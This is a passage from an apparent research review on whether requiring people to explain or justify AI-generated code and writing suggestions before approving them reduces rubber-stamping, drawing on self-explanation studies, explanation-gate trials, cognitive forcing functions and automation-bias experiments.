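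Oertel and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of how much honest self-report would miss. A rule that sent back any AI-assisted code whose author rated their own understanding at 3 or below would have stopped 6 of the 33 participants. Ten participants later said they had checked the code only superficially, so the rule would have missed at least four of them, who had rated their understanding at 4 or 5.

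## Experiments on explaining as a way to learn

Working out an explanation might help an overseer understand an artifact they had misread without realising it. Educational psychologists have studied self-explanation in students since the 1980s, and their experiments are the best evidence that requiring an explanation could create understanding. But most of these experiments used correct material, whereas an overseer has to find the artifacts that are wrong.

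### What strong students do with a worked example

*Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) followed eight students who had not taken university physics through a textbook chapter on forces. The students talked aloud while studying three worked examples, then solved 19 problems. Worked examples list the steps of a solution but mostly leave out the reasons. One example treated the knot joining three strings as "the body" without stating that the forces must cancel out at the knot. The researchers compared the four students who solved the most problems, averaging 82%, with the four who solved the fewest, averaging 46%.

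The researchers sorted the students' remarks into explanations, which added something substantive about the physics, monitoring statements, which reported whether the student was following, and a remainder that was mostly paraphrases. By the published count, the stronger students gave 15.3 explanations per example and the weaker ones 2.8. The stronger students supplied missing reasons, such as when a step applies or what it is for. About a third of the weaker students' comments on the physics only put the diagram into words.

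The stronger students also noticed far more often that they did not understand something, 9.3 times per example compared with 1.1 for the weaker students. Three of the four stronger students were puzzled by the instruction about the knot, which none of the weaker students questioned. When the weaker students commented on their own comprehension, they said 85% of the time that they understood. Before studying the examples, the two groups knew equally much about Newton's laws, stating on average 5.5 of the 12 components into which the researchers had divided them. While studying the examples, the stronger students voiced three more components and the weaker ones almost none.

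The study had eight students and grouped them by their results, so it cannot show whether explaining caused the success. Able students may simply explain more, and the stronger group also spent longer on each example, 13 minutes compared with about 7.

### Asking everyone to explain

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted students to explain a text about the human circulatory system. The text had 101 sentences, each on its own sheet of paper. Fourteen eighth-graders explained every sentence aloud after reading it, while ten others read the text twice. The experimenter asked the explainers to elaborate when an answer was vague, and asked them at 22 points what a part of the system was for.

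Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among the explainers and 22 among the rereaders. The hardest questions required students to work out something the text did not state, such as why a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart would make oxygen delivery less efficient. On those questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The researchers also reconstructed each student's idea of how blood circulates. Eight of the 14 explainers finished with the full correct model, in which blood returns to the heart between the lungs and the rest of the body. Only two of nine rereaders did, excluding one who knew it from the start. But the explainers studied for an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 6 minutes for the rereaders, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra hour.

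Explaining could help learners by filling gaps. No textbook states every connection between the facts it gives, so readers have to infer some of them. The researchers counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. For example, one student read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the body, and said that the septum between them must be like a wall that keeps the blood from mixing. Replacing "transport" with "carry" did not count. About 41% of the self-explanations connected a sentence to earlier ones, and 30% drew on common sense or background knowledge. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up to the physics study, similarly describes students using inference to complete their partial understanding of the principles.

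Explaining could also help students repair a wrong mental model. One boy at first believed that blood goes straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart, he explained that it had to go back there first and be pumped again. Explaining one sentence at a time gave him a chance to notice the conflict between the text and his belief.

Explaining a whole topic at once may not do this. Chi and colleagues describe a student from another researcher's study who had read about blood clots and correctly explained that platelets form a scab over a cut. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. He had learned the new account but kept his old theory. An overseer could explain accurately what a function's documentation describes and still think the code does something else.

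Chi and colleagues recommend asking for small, partial explanations to help people learn, and suggest that complete ones may be better suited to assessing understanding. An explanation requirement is supposed to serve both purposes, and these can conflict. An overseer might learn most from talking through the code line by line, but a grader can more easily judge a finished paragraph. Approvers also have to write for a grader, while self-explanations are private and may make sense only to the person who gives them.

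### How much explaining helps on average

In 2018, Bisra and colleagues combined 69 results from 64 research reports, covering 5,917 learners. They included only experiments that compared people told to explain things to themselves with people not told to, and left out those in which people explained to someone else. The average benefit was g = 0.55 (uncertainty range 0.45 to 0.65).

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much individuals vary:

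g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the explainers' average score, M₂ is the comparison group's, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.55 means the average explainer did better than about 71% of the comparison group.

The benefit was 0.67 when the comparison group got nothing extra, 0.35 when it read a ready-made explanation, and 0.30 when it used some other study technique. The 0.35 figure is more relevant to overseers, because most of them could ask the AI to explain its own work. It is based on only six results, but it suggests that an overseer would learn more by writing an explanation than by reading one. In one of the experiments, learners who could call up a ready-made explanation did worse than those who could not, perhaps because they put less effort into their own.

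Bisra and colleagues also compared types of prompt. The table gives their averages, as listed in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers. The approval-form questions are invented examples of what each type might look like for the bill-splitting function.

| What the prompt asked for | A similar question on an approval form | g | Number of results |
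| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain part of the material | How does the function get from the total to the shares? | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify your own choice | Why are you approving this function? | 0.42 | 20 |
| Justify someone else's choice | Why did the AI round each share? | 0.43 | 8 |
| Describe your own planning or performance (metacognitive) | How did you check this function? | 0.19 | 3 |

The first question is a sensible starting point for a requirement, but the table is weak evidence that it works better than the second. The averages come from different experiments with different subjects and tests, and follow-up comparisons did not find a reliable difference between explaining and justifying. The metacognitive average could be due to chance, and so could the 0.24 for prompts that let people choose an explanation from a list, which is based on two results. Still, people plausibly learn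 little about code by ticking a box or describing how they checked it, since they can do either without thinking about how the code works.

Some other details are encouraging. The nine results from computer science averaged 0.76. Prompts after the material worked about as well as prompts during it (0.57 and 0.52), and an approval form usually comes at the end. The average was 0.61 where researchers checked that people had really explained and 0.41 where researchers did not check, though this difference could be due to chance.

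Extra study time is a larger concern. For 47 of the 69 results, the researchers had not reported how the groups' study times compared. The average benefit was 0.72 where explainers took longer (16 results) and 0.41 where times were equal (5 results). Bisra and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant and conclude that explaining uses time efficiently. But with only five equal-time results, a real difference would be hard to detect. Those five results are also the fairest guide to what explaining adds beyond longer study, and they suggest a benefit about a quarter smaller than the overall average. In one experiment, primary-school children who spent the time on extra mathematics problems did about as well as those who explained.

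Three psychologists who combined the results of the mathematics experiments in 2017 were more cautious. They found small to moderate improvements on tests given right after the lesson, whether or not the researchers had equalised study time. But they found much less evidence that explaining reliably helps in ordinary classrooms, or that the benefit lasts.

Whether the benefits last matters little to an overseer who has to decide this afternoon, but more to a team that expects the approver to repair the code in six months. The doubt about classrooms is more worrying, because an office is more like a classroom than a laboratory. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, a researcher beside the learners asked what they meant whenever their explanations were vague. The 2017 team found larger immediate benefits where learners had help in producing good explanations, such as training or a partly structured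 answer. An overseer filling in an empty text box gets none of this help.

### Explaining something that is wrong

Explaining can also make learning worse. *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a review of when prompting people to explain helps them learn, reports a growing number of studies in which the prompts improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder showed one way this can happen in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). They asked 240 people to learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise the answers. Each also had a feature suited to a hot or cold climate, such as heavy insulation. For some participants the climate always matched the category, while for others two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern.

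After each answer, half of the participants explained why the vehicle might belong to its category, and half said aloud what they were thinking. When there were exceptions, 52% of the explainers never got all ten right in a single round, despite having up to 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate features better and the colours worse.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which individuals often gave to charity, and the result was similar. The comparison group knew they would have to explain later but did not explain while learning. When the patterns had exceptions, the explainers made more errors than this group, especially on the exceptions, and they still made more errors in the fifth and last round. Williams and colleagues conclude that asking "why" leads people to look for broad patterns at the expense of individual cases.

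A fault in AI-written code is often an exception of this kind. Most lines follow the usual pattern, and an overseer who explains the function by that pattern may miss the one that doesn't. The comparison is not exact, because a software fault has a cause and an overseer can reread the line, whereas the exceptions in the first experiment were random and participants had seven seconds to study each vehicle. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that explaining an anomaly can lead people to a better theory, but an overseer has to notice the anomaly first.

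Explaining a claim can also make people believe it more. Koehler's 1991 review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He proposes that they temporarily assume the claim is true, consider how well it fits the evidence under that assumption, and afterward keep some of the confidence this gave them. According to the psychologists Tešić and Hahn, later research has consistently found that an explanation for something increases confidence in it.

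This is compatible with the finding that people feel less sure of their understanding after explaining a device, because judging how well you understand something is different from judging whether it is right. After explaining a piece of code, an overseer could be less sure they understand it but more confident that it works, which is a bad combination for someone deciding whether to approve it.

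In a 1999 experiment on analogies, people who gave reasons for their judgements rated the matches between pairs of stories as sounder than a control group did, and were worse at distinguishing real analogies from superficial resemblances. Explaining had therefore made them both more lenient and less discerning. If it raised confidence in right and wrong claims equally, it would make overseers more lenient but no less discerning.

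The bill-splitting function, which leaves one cent unpaid when three people share $10.00, illustrates these hazards. An overseer might correctly explain that the function rounds each share so that nobody owes a fraction of a cent, which gives the rounding a sensible purpose. The overseer might then assume that the shares add up to the bill, because a function for splitting bills is meant to ensure that. This assumption completes the explanation, but the code doesn't guarantee that it holds.

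A student can usually make such an inference about a textbook safely. About a quarter of the self-explanations that Chi and colleagues recorded were wrong, apparently without harming learning. The researchers suggest that later sentences, which were always correct, exposed the mistakes. Nothing later in the faulty function contradicts the overseer's assumption, so the overseer will keep it unless they add up the shares or run the code. An overseer who supplies a missing reason for a faulty line may also be inventing one, whereas a student who does this with a textbook recovers something its author knew.

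The 2017 mathematics team advises teachers to have students explain correct material and explain why common misconceptions are incorrect. Teachers can follow this advice because they already know what is correct. An overseer still has to find out whether the function works, so an approval form can't specify whether to explain why it works or why it doesn't.

One response is to ask for the opposite explanation as well, for example "If this function returned a wrong answer, what would be the most likely reason?" If Koehler's account is right, this should make the overseer more suspicious of both faulty and correct functions, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate could rise together. A safer addition is to have the overseer work out or run a specific case, because the result can contradict what they believe.

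The experiments in this section don't show how these effects balance out. Most of them measured how much people learned from correct material or how strongly they believed a claim, not whether explaining helped anyone find a planted error. The benefit of 0.55 therefore doesn't measure improvement in catching bad outputs.

### A test that teaches

Explaining can create understanding, so a good explanation may not reflect what the overseer understood beforehand. Chi and colleagues similarly distinguish self-explaining from thinking aloud, in which people say what passes through their minds while solving a problem. Psychologists often use thinking aloud on the assumption that it displays people's thinking without changing it, whereas people who self-explain add new inferences as they go.

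The 1994 study reported how many inferences each explainer made and their final model of the circulatory system. A grader who failed every explainer with fewer than 35 inferences would have flagged five of the six students who finished without the full correct model and none of the eight who finished with it, for a detection rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of zero. The sample is tiny, and the cutoff of 35 was chosen in hindsight to make the result look as good as possible. The researchers also had up to three hours of each student's speech to work from, and the students had no reason to bluff. Even so, this suggests that explanations can separate people who have understood something from people who haven't, at least when someone reads them closely for what they add.

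Those rates describe the students after they had explained. Two of the nine rereaders reached the correct model. If the explainers had only read the text and done equally well, about three of the 14 would have reached it. The other 11 or so would have "approved" the text without the correct model, and the grader would have flagged five of them, or 45%. The same explanations and cutoff therefore give a detection rate of 83% when judged against what people understood after explaining, but 45% when judged against what they understood before.

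The grader would have missed the other six. One of them never reached the correct model but made enough inferences to pass. The other five learned the material before any decision took effect, so they count as successes if the aim is to keep bad outputs out of use. But all six are a problem for a manager who wants to know how carefully people normally review. Suppose a team must explain one approval in twenty, chosen at random after the overseer has clicked "approve". If its members behaved like Chi and colleagues' students, they would end up understanding 57% of the outputs they had to explain, but only about 22% of the rest. The manager would see the 57% and might assume that it applied to every approval.

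Testing people before they explain does not fully solve this, because a test can teach too. An overseer who has just answered a question about how the shares add up will write a better explanation. Researchers can measure the effect of explaining by randomly assigning half of the overseers to take an independent test before explaining and half after. The difference between the groups' average test scores shows how much explaining improved understanding. It still doesn't show which individuals understood at the start, since nobody takes the test both before and after explaining.

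A workplace could partly answer this by recording each overseer's decision before asking for an explanation, then letting them change it. Each withdrawn approval would show that the overseer changed their mind after looking again. This would work only for outputs that contain errors, because an overseer who belatedly understands a correct output has no reason to withdraw approval. To learn anything from correct outputs, the workplace would have to plant errors in some of them.

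## Experiments that made people explain or justify AI output

Since 2024, researchers have run a few trials in which people had to explain AI output, or justify accepting it, before they could use it. These trials are closer to an overseer's job than studying a textbook is, because participants had to decide what to do with the AI's output. The most ambitious trial required novice programmers to explain AI-generated code before using it, then separately tested whether they could repair their own code.

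### A gate for novice programmers

The 78 novices in Sankaranarayanan's trial were 53 undergraduates and 25 recent graduates of an intensive coding course. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the programming framework they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a web app in which students log in, enrol in courses and see a warning when two courses clash. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. One group wrote the code by hand, using only the official documentation. Another had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their code editor and could insert its code with one click. The third had the same model, but the model's code had to go through the gate.

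The gate appeared whenever two or more lines of AI-generated code were about to enter the program. It prompted the participant to explain the causal logic of the code and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the app stores and displays). GPT-4o, a model from a different company, then scored the explanation from 1 to 5. The examples below paraphrase the ones Sankaranarayanan used to calibrate the grader.

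| Score | What the explanation does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Restates the code, goes in circles or is irrelevant | Clicking the button adds the course to the list |
| 2 | Names one relevant feature without connecting it to others | A function sends the course to the database, then the screen changes |
| 3 (pass) | Explains how the parts interact and why the code works | The app waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list, so the two can't disagree |
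| 4 | Begins to cover unusual cases or limitations | The code copes with a failed server call, but perhaps not with a slow one |
| 5 | Covers unusual cases and the wider design | The app updates the list at once and undoes the change if the request fails |

When an explanation scored below 3, the grader asked two or three guiding questions without revealing the answer. Participants kept trying until they passed.

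After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and introduced a bug into each participant's app. The working version waited for the server's reply before it showed a course as added, and undid the change if the server reported a failure. The broken version did neither, so a course could appear in a student's list and then disappear when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

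| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on automated checks of the app | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two AI groups built apps of about the same quality, but the gated group's repair rate was 38 percentage points higher. With only 26 people per group, the uncertainty range is about 14 to 63 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance but could be much smaller or larger than 38 points. The gated group also took about a third longer to build the app.

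The results also show why working code is poor evidence of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Copilot likewise improved people's performance on a task but not their understanding of the code. Participants who understood the code better looked back at what they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others.

### Three reasons the gated group may have done better

The obvious reason is that explaining the code made people understand it. One gated participant told Sankaranarayanan that they had been about to click "Apply" and move on, but realised at the gate that they didn't know why the state was updating. An explanation requirement is supposed to prompt this kind of discovery in an overconfident overseer.

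Sankaranarayanan concedes that the gate may have helped partly by slowing people down, apart from any effect of the explanations. The median participant spent 14.2 minutes at the gate, which accounts for most of the extra building time. Someone who has to wait two minutes in front of a block of code may read it even if they don't have to write anything. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed another group that faced an equal delay without having to explain.

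The gate may also have prepared people for this particular repair. Its questions always covered state updates, and Sankaranarayanan planted the fault in a state update. The fault removed the steps that wait for the database and undo a failed change, which are described in the gate's calibration examples for scores of 3 and 5 respectively. Among the gated participants who fixed the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look.

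The result still has some value, because a good approval form would also direct attention to the parts of a program most likely to fail. But people who design real approval forms usually don't know where the fault will be, and the trial can't show how much the gate would have helped with a fault that its standard question didn't point to, such as an error in how the app calculates whether two courses overlap.

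Some people with unrestricted AI made up for the lack of a gate by questioning the AI. The six who managed the repair had asked an average of 4.2 questions about how or why its code worked, compared with 0.4 among the 20 who failed. Nobody assigned them to ask questions, so the six may have been better programmers.

### What a pass at the gate was worth

The gate can also be judged as a test of understanding. AI-generated code entered the program only after the user had given a passing explanation, yet 10 of the 26 gated participants (38%) could not repair the fault. By the strict standard of the repair task, those participants had passed without understanding their code well enough.

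That is probably too harsh, because repairing code takes skill as well as understanding. Eight of the 26 people who coded by hand also failed. Suppose that all 26 understood their own code, and that nobody can repair code they don't understand. Then 69% of people who understand their code would be able to repair it, and since 16 people in the gated group succeeded, about 23 of its 26 members would have understood theirs. On those assumptions, about 11% of the people who passed the gate lacked understanding, compared with about 67% of the people with unrestricted AI.

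This lower figure is only a rough guide, because some of the people who coded by hand may have faced a different repair. Sankaranarayanan checked that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment feature before breaking it, but the people who coded by hand had met only 42% of the app's requirements on average. The comparison still shows how much an assessment of the gate depends on what the repair task measures.

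Because people could retry the gate until they passed, nobody was still failing at the end. The final verdicts therefore flagged none of the ten people who went on to fail the repair and none of the 16 who succeeded, so the detection and false alarm rates were both zero. A gate with unlimited retries can teach people or slow them down, but its final verdict can't distinguish those who will fail from those who will succeed.

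First attempts might be more informative. The 26 participants made 412 attempts over 172 encounters with the gate, an average of 2.4 per encounter and most often two. If every encounter ended in a pass, the grader rejected 240 explanations. In 62% of the rejected explanations, participants repeated their prompt or the names of variables without explaining what caused what.

Many participants passed after one round of guiding questions. The questions may have helped them work out how the code operated, or may have shown them what kind of sentence would pass. A researcher could test this by checking whether participants who passed after a low first score failed the repair more often. Sankaranarayanan's software recorded each score and the number of attempts, but the paper does not report that comparison. To protect participants' privacy, the software did not store their explanations, so nobody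 can regrade them.

The paper describes a gated participant who gave mostly circular answers and then failed the repair, which is consistent with low scores revealing missing understanding. But this was one of a few cases chosen as illustrations. Even the full records would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, because only ten gated participants failed. If seven of those ten had scored poorly at first, the estimate would be 70%, with an uncertainty range from about 35% to 93%.

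### No clear gain in a programming class

An earlier trial that included an explanation requirement found no clear benefit. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared seven ways of making students engage with AI-generated code before using it, with 82 participants from the same university course on data structures. One group of ten students had to answer three to five questions about important parts of the code in their own words. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 and gave feedback, and the software showed the correct answer after three attempts.

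The comparison group of 11 students saw the same code with an AI explanation and could study it as much or as little as they liked. Everyone then wrote two similar programs without AI. The comparison group averaged 31.5%. The highest-scoring of the seven techniques, with an average of 58.3%, revealed the code line by line as students answered multiple-choice questions about the next step. None of the seven produced a statistically significant improvement.

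With about ten students per group and such varied scores, the trial could easily have missed even a 20-point gain. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 153 participants. So the trial is weak evidence against the explanation requirement. Several students said the questions made them think harder about the code, but other comments suggest some reasons the requirement might disappoint. One student complained that the technique helped them understand "just little bits of it" rather than the whole, and another that it asked about lines whose purpose was obvious.

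A follow-up with 42 students had a better design because each student tried every technique, each on a different topic. The researchers combined the explanation questions with an exercise in which students stepped through the code and predicted the values of its variables. They also changed the line-by-line technique so that students had to describe the next step in their own words. In the comparison version, students could now read an explanation of each line by pointing at it. Afterwards, students filled in missing lines of similar programs without AI.

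| | Average score without AI | Average time with the AI code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the code and its explanations | 57.6% | 7 min 51 s |
| Describe each step before seeing it | 55.0% | 14 min 17 s |
| Predict values, then explain the code | 64.3% | 20 min 51 s |

Chance could explain the differences in scores but not those in time. Students who predicted and explained spent almost three times as long as students who only read.

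Sankaranarayanan's effect may be much larger partly because the trials had different comparison groups. Students in the data structures course were there to learn, and the researchers told them to move on once they felt confident that they understood. Their AI also explained its code without being asked. The novices with unrestricted AI were building an app under a time limit, and screen recordings showed that those who only gave the AI instructions rarely scrolled through its code before applying it. Requiring an explanation should help most where people would otherwise barely read the output. This fits the finding by Bisra and colleagues that self-explanation helps less when the comparison group gets a ready-made explanation.

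The studies also measured different outcomes. Sankaranarayanan's participants had to restore something they had already explained, while the students had to write new code. An overseer's job is closer to the first task, although an overseer also has to notice the problem without being told there is one.

### Reasons for accepting writing suggestions

The clearest evidence that asking for reasons can improve decisions about AI output comes from a writing experiment. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a justification requirement in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, a language model, then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed.

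Of the four flawed suggestions, one offered an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, another recommended an irrelevant source of data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the fourth moved the main hypothesis to the end of a long introduction. The researchers checked a random sample of 152 suggestions and found that 147 were as sound or as flawed as intended. Students saw an on-screen reminder that AI can make mistakes.

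In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. In another, 64 students did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Difference between the two rates | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 20 of 65 (31%) | 10 of 64 (16%) |

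Students who gave reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, but that difference could be chance. They became much better at telling good suggestions from bad, with the gap between the two acceptance rates almost tripling from 16 points. Xu and colleagues' lay raters also had a 16-point gap.

Few changes to how people receive AI advice make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice. People with a richer interface followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but also incorrect advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%), so the difference between the two rates hardly changed. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice with a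 permanent disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer. All three changes reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally did not make people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Tao and colleagues also had a third group, whose members could accept all the suggestions at once, as commercial writing tools often allow. Of these, 32% accepted everything, about the same as in the group that decided on each suggestion separately, so the extra clicks alone did little to stop wholesale acceptance. Having to give reasons appeared to halve it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

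Most of the benefit came from students who did not accept every suggestion. These students accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions when they did not have to give reasons and about 30% when they did. The requirement therefore also seems to have made a difference to students who were already somewhat selective.

### Why giving reasons might have worked

Fernbach and colleagues found that listing reasons doesn't reduce people's confidence in their understanding, which gave little reason to expect this result. But the writing students had just written the proposal and could compare each suggestion with it, so they didn't need to discover gaps in their understanding of a mechanism. Finding a reason would have made them look closely if they hadn't been already. An overseer who approves unfamiliar code may lack the knowledge to judge it, so looking for a reason may not be enough.

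Fear of being caught can't explain much of the effect, because the activity was anonymous and nobody graded the reasons. The students knew a class discussion would follow, but this was true of both groups.

Extra time might explain some of the effect. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time spent deciding was 296.6 seconds when asked for reasons and 120.5 seconds when not, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of time and effort. They also note that asking for reasons may hint that some suggestions are bad. But they point out that suspicious students should also have rejected more of the sound suggestions, and they didn't. This is evidence against general suspicion, but extra time could still explain some of the effect, since people who read more carefully would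 also get better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones.

Students in Tao and colleagues' study had to explain both acceptance and rejection, so they could not save effort by choosing one or the other. Most approval rules do not work this way. Green describes a rule that requires reasons only for overriding an algorithm, which makes agreement easier. If overseers had to explain only their approvals, rejection would take less effort, and tired overseers might start sending back good work. Tao and colleagues' results may therefore not carry over to a rule that requires explanations only for approval.

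The experiment also had many more flawed suggestions than a good AI system would produce. Flawed suggestions made up about 45% of the suggestions students accepted without giving reasons and 32% of those they accepted with reasons. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the figures would be about 8% and 5%. That would still be a useful reduction, but the acceptance rates might change, because people who rarely see a bad suggestion may stop looking for one.

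### What the students wrote

The students' written reasons were much weaker than their decisions. When students accepted flawed suggestions, the most common reason was a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding". Others relied on a rule of thumb, for example that more evidence always helps, without considering whether this evidence was good. Some repeated the benefits claimed in the AI's output, particularly for the misplaced hypothesis.

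Students who rejected a flawed suggestion had often missed the flaw. In the clearest case, an invented theory, only 14 of the 64 students questioned whether the theory was true. Some had tried to look up the theory or its source, some knew enough about learning research to find it implausible, and others were unsure. Another 18 students rejected the suggestion only because the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. One asked why they would propose evidence against their own side. A student who reasons this way would also reject a real theory that challenged their argument.

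At least 32 students therefore rejected the invented theory, but no more than 44% of them gave the right reason. Most students who rejected the illogical conclusion correctly identified the error, which they could find by thinking about what was on the screen. Recognising an invented theory required outside knowledge or a search. Tao and colleagues worry that the requirement will mainly help students who already have the relevant knowledge, but could not test this because they had not measured students' knowledge beforehand.

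A grader could try to detect rubber-stamping by failing every vague endorsement, such as "worth adding", but Tao and colleagues' analysis doesn't show how many false alarms this would raise. They analysed only the reasons that students gave for decisions about flawed suggestions, and students may have been just as vague when they accepted sound ones. "Stronger evidence" is an adequate reason for accepting a suggestion that does strengthen the evidence. If a third of the reasons for accepting sound suggestions were equally vague, a strict grader would have raised many false alarms.

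Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the explanation "Not really necessary." Their decisions were right, but the explanation doesn't show whether they had thought carefully. A grader who failed them for vagueness would delay people who had made the correct choice.

### What friction achieves without an explanation

Both successful trials made people spend more time with the AI output, so it helps to know what delay and interruption can achieve alone. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied "cognitive forcing functions", interruptions that make people think at the moment of decision. The 199 participants in the analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave suggestions with explanations.

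Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. None of the participants had to explain anything. When the AI had misidentified an ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ reliably, so waiting may have worked about as well as making a choice first.

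This makes Sankaranarayanan's concession about friction more serious. If a 30-second wait can reduce overreliance, some of the gate's benefit could come from the interruption. But the obstacles did not improve decisions overall, since people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. With an obstacle, they did better when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Friction seems to have made people less willing to follow the AI, including when it was right. Tao and colleagues' students did better, which is some reason to think that having to give reasons helps beyond the delay it causes.

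When the AI was wrong, people who faced the obstacles also did worse than people with no AI, identifying the right ingredient 27% of the time compared with 49%. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the obstacles, at least when they had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

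### Knowing that one will have to answer for a decision

Older aviation research tested whether people rely less on automation when they expect to answer for their decisions. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the problem these experiments were meant to solve. In a simulated flight task, 40 students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were always right.

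The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time. Psychologists call both tendencies automation bias.

In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than people who were not accountable. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring decisions, defines accountability as an obligation to explain and justify a decision. The experiment's result supports the idea that requiring explanations could deter rubber-stamping.

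The effect did not appear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots trained on highly automated cockpits fly airline-style scenarios, and imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance. One possible reason is that pilots already know they must answer for their mistakes, so a further demand in an experiment adds little. The same could be true of a senior engineer whose name is on every change. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

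Reminding people of their role seems to do even less. *Check the box!* told some participants that they were responsible for the hiring decision, and this did not make them verify the AI system's output more thoroughly. Telling participants that the system could make errors did make them more thorough. Nobody had to explain a decision, so the result provides little evidence about explanation requirements, but it is a reason not to rely on a line at the top of an approval form about who is responsible.

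Accountability has also had mixed results outside automation. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not reduce self-interested moral judgements, whether people had to answer for how they reached a judgement or for the judgement itself. The article cites earlier reviews in which the effects of accountability varied with task difficulty and with who was holding people to account.

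Paying people for accuracy can make them rely less on AI advice, even when they don't have to explain their answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or admit that they didn't know. When they had access to AI advice that was usually wrong, they almost never admitted ignorance. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, people asked for less advice, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more correct answers, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without AI.

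### What the trials share and lack

The three trials that required explanations or reasons each took place in a single course or a session of a few hours, used students or recent graduates, and compared the average results of groups that did and didn't have to write something. They can therefore show whether the requirement improves decisions or understanding, but not how well it detects rubber-stamp approval.

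To measure how well explanations expose rubber-stamping, researchers would have to grade each person's first, uncoached explanation and give an independent test covering faults that the explanation question did not hint at. If 60 of 200 reviewers failed the test and 48 of those 60 had given poor explanations, the detection rate would be 80%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The false alarm rate would be the share of the other 140 who had given poor explanations. Existing experiments have been about this large. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, analysed 199 people.

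A better comparison group would show how much of the benefit comes from explaining. Some reviewers could spend as long writing something dull as others spend explaining, with the AI output still on the screen. Meyers and colleagues, for example, had people copy out a description of a bedroom. If the reviewers doing the dull task caught as many planted errors as those who explained, a timer that delayed approval would work as well as requiring an explanation.

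The other large gap is the lack of trials with professionals. Sankaranarayanan suggests that the gate might burden expert programmers without helping them, because they already have good mental models of how code works. Experts may still need it when they work outside their specialism or review more code than they can read. The pilots' results are a reason for caution, but the pilots were flying an aircraft through its automated systems, which is quite different from deciding whether to approve finished work.

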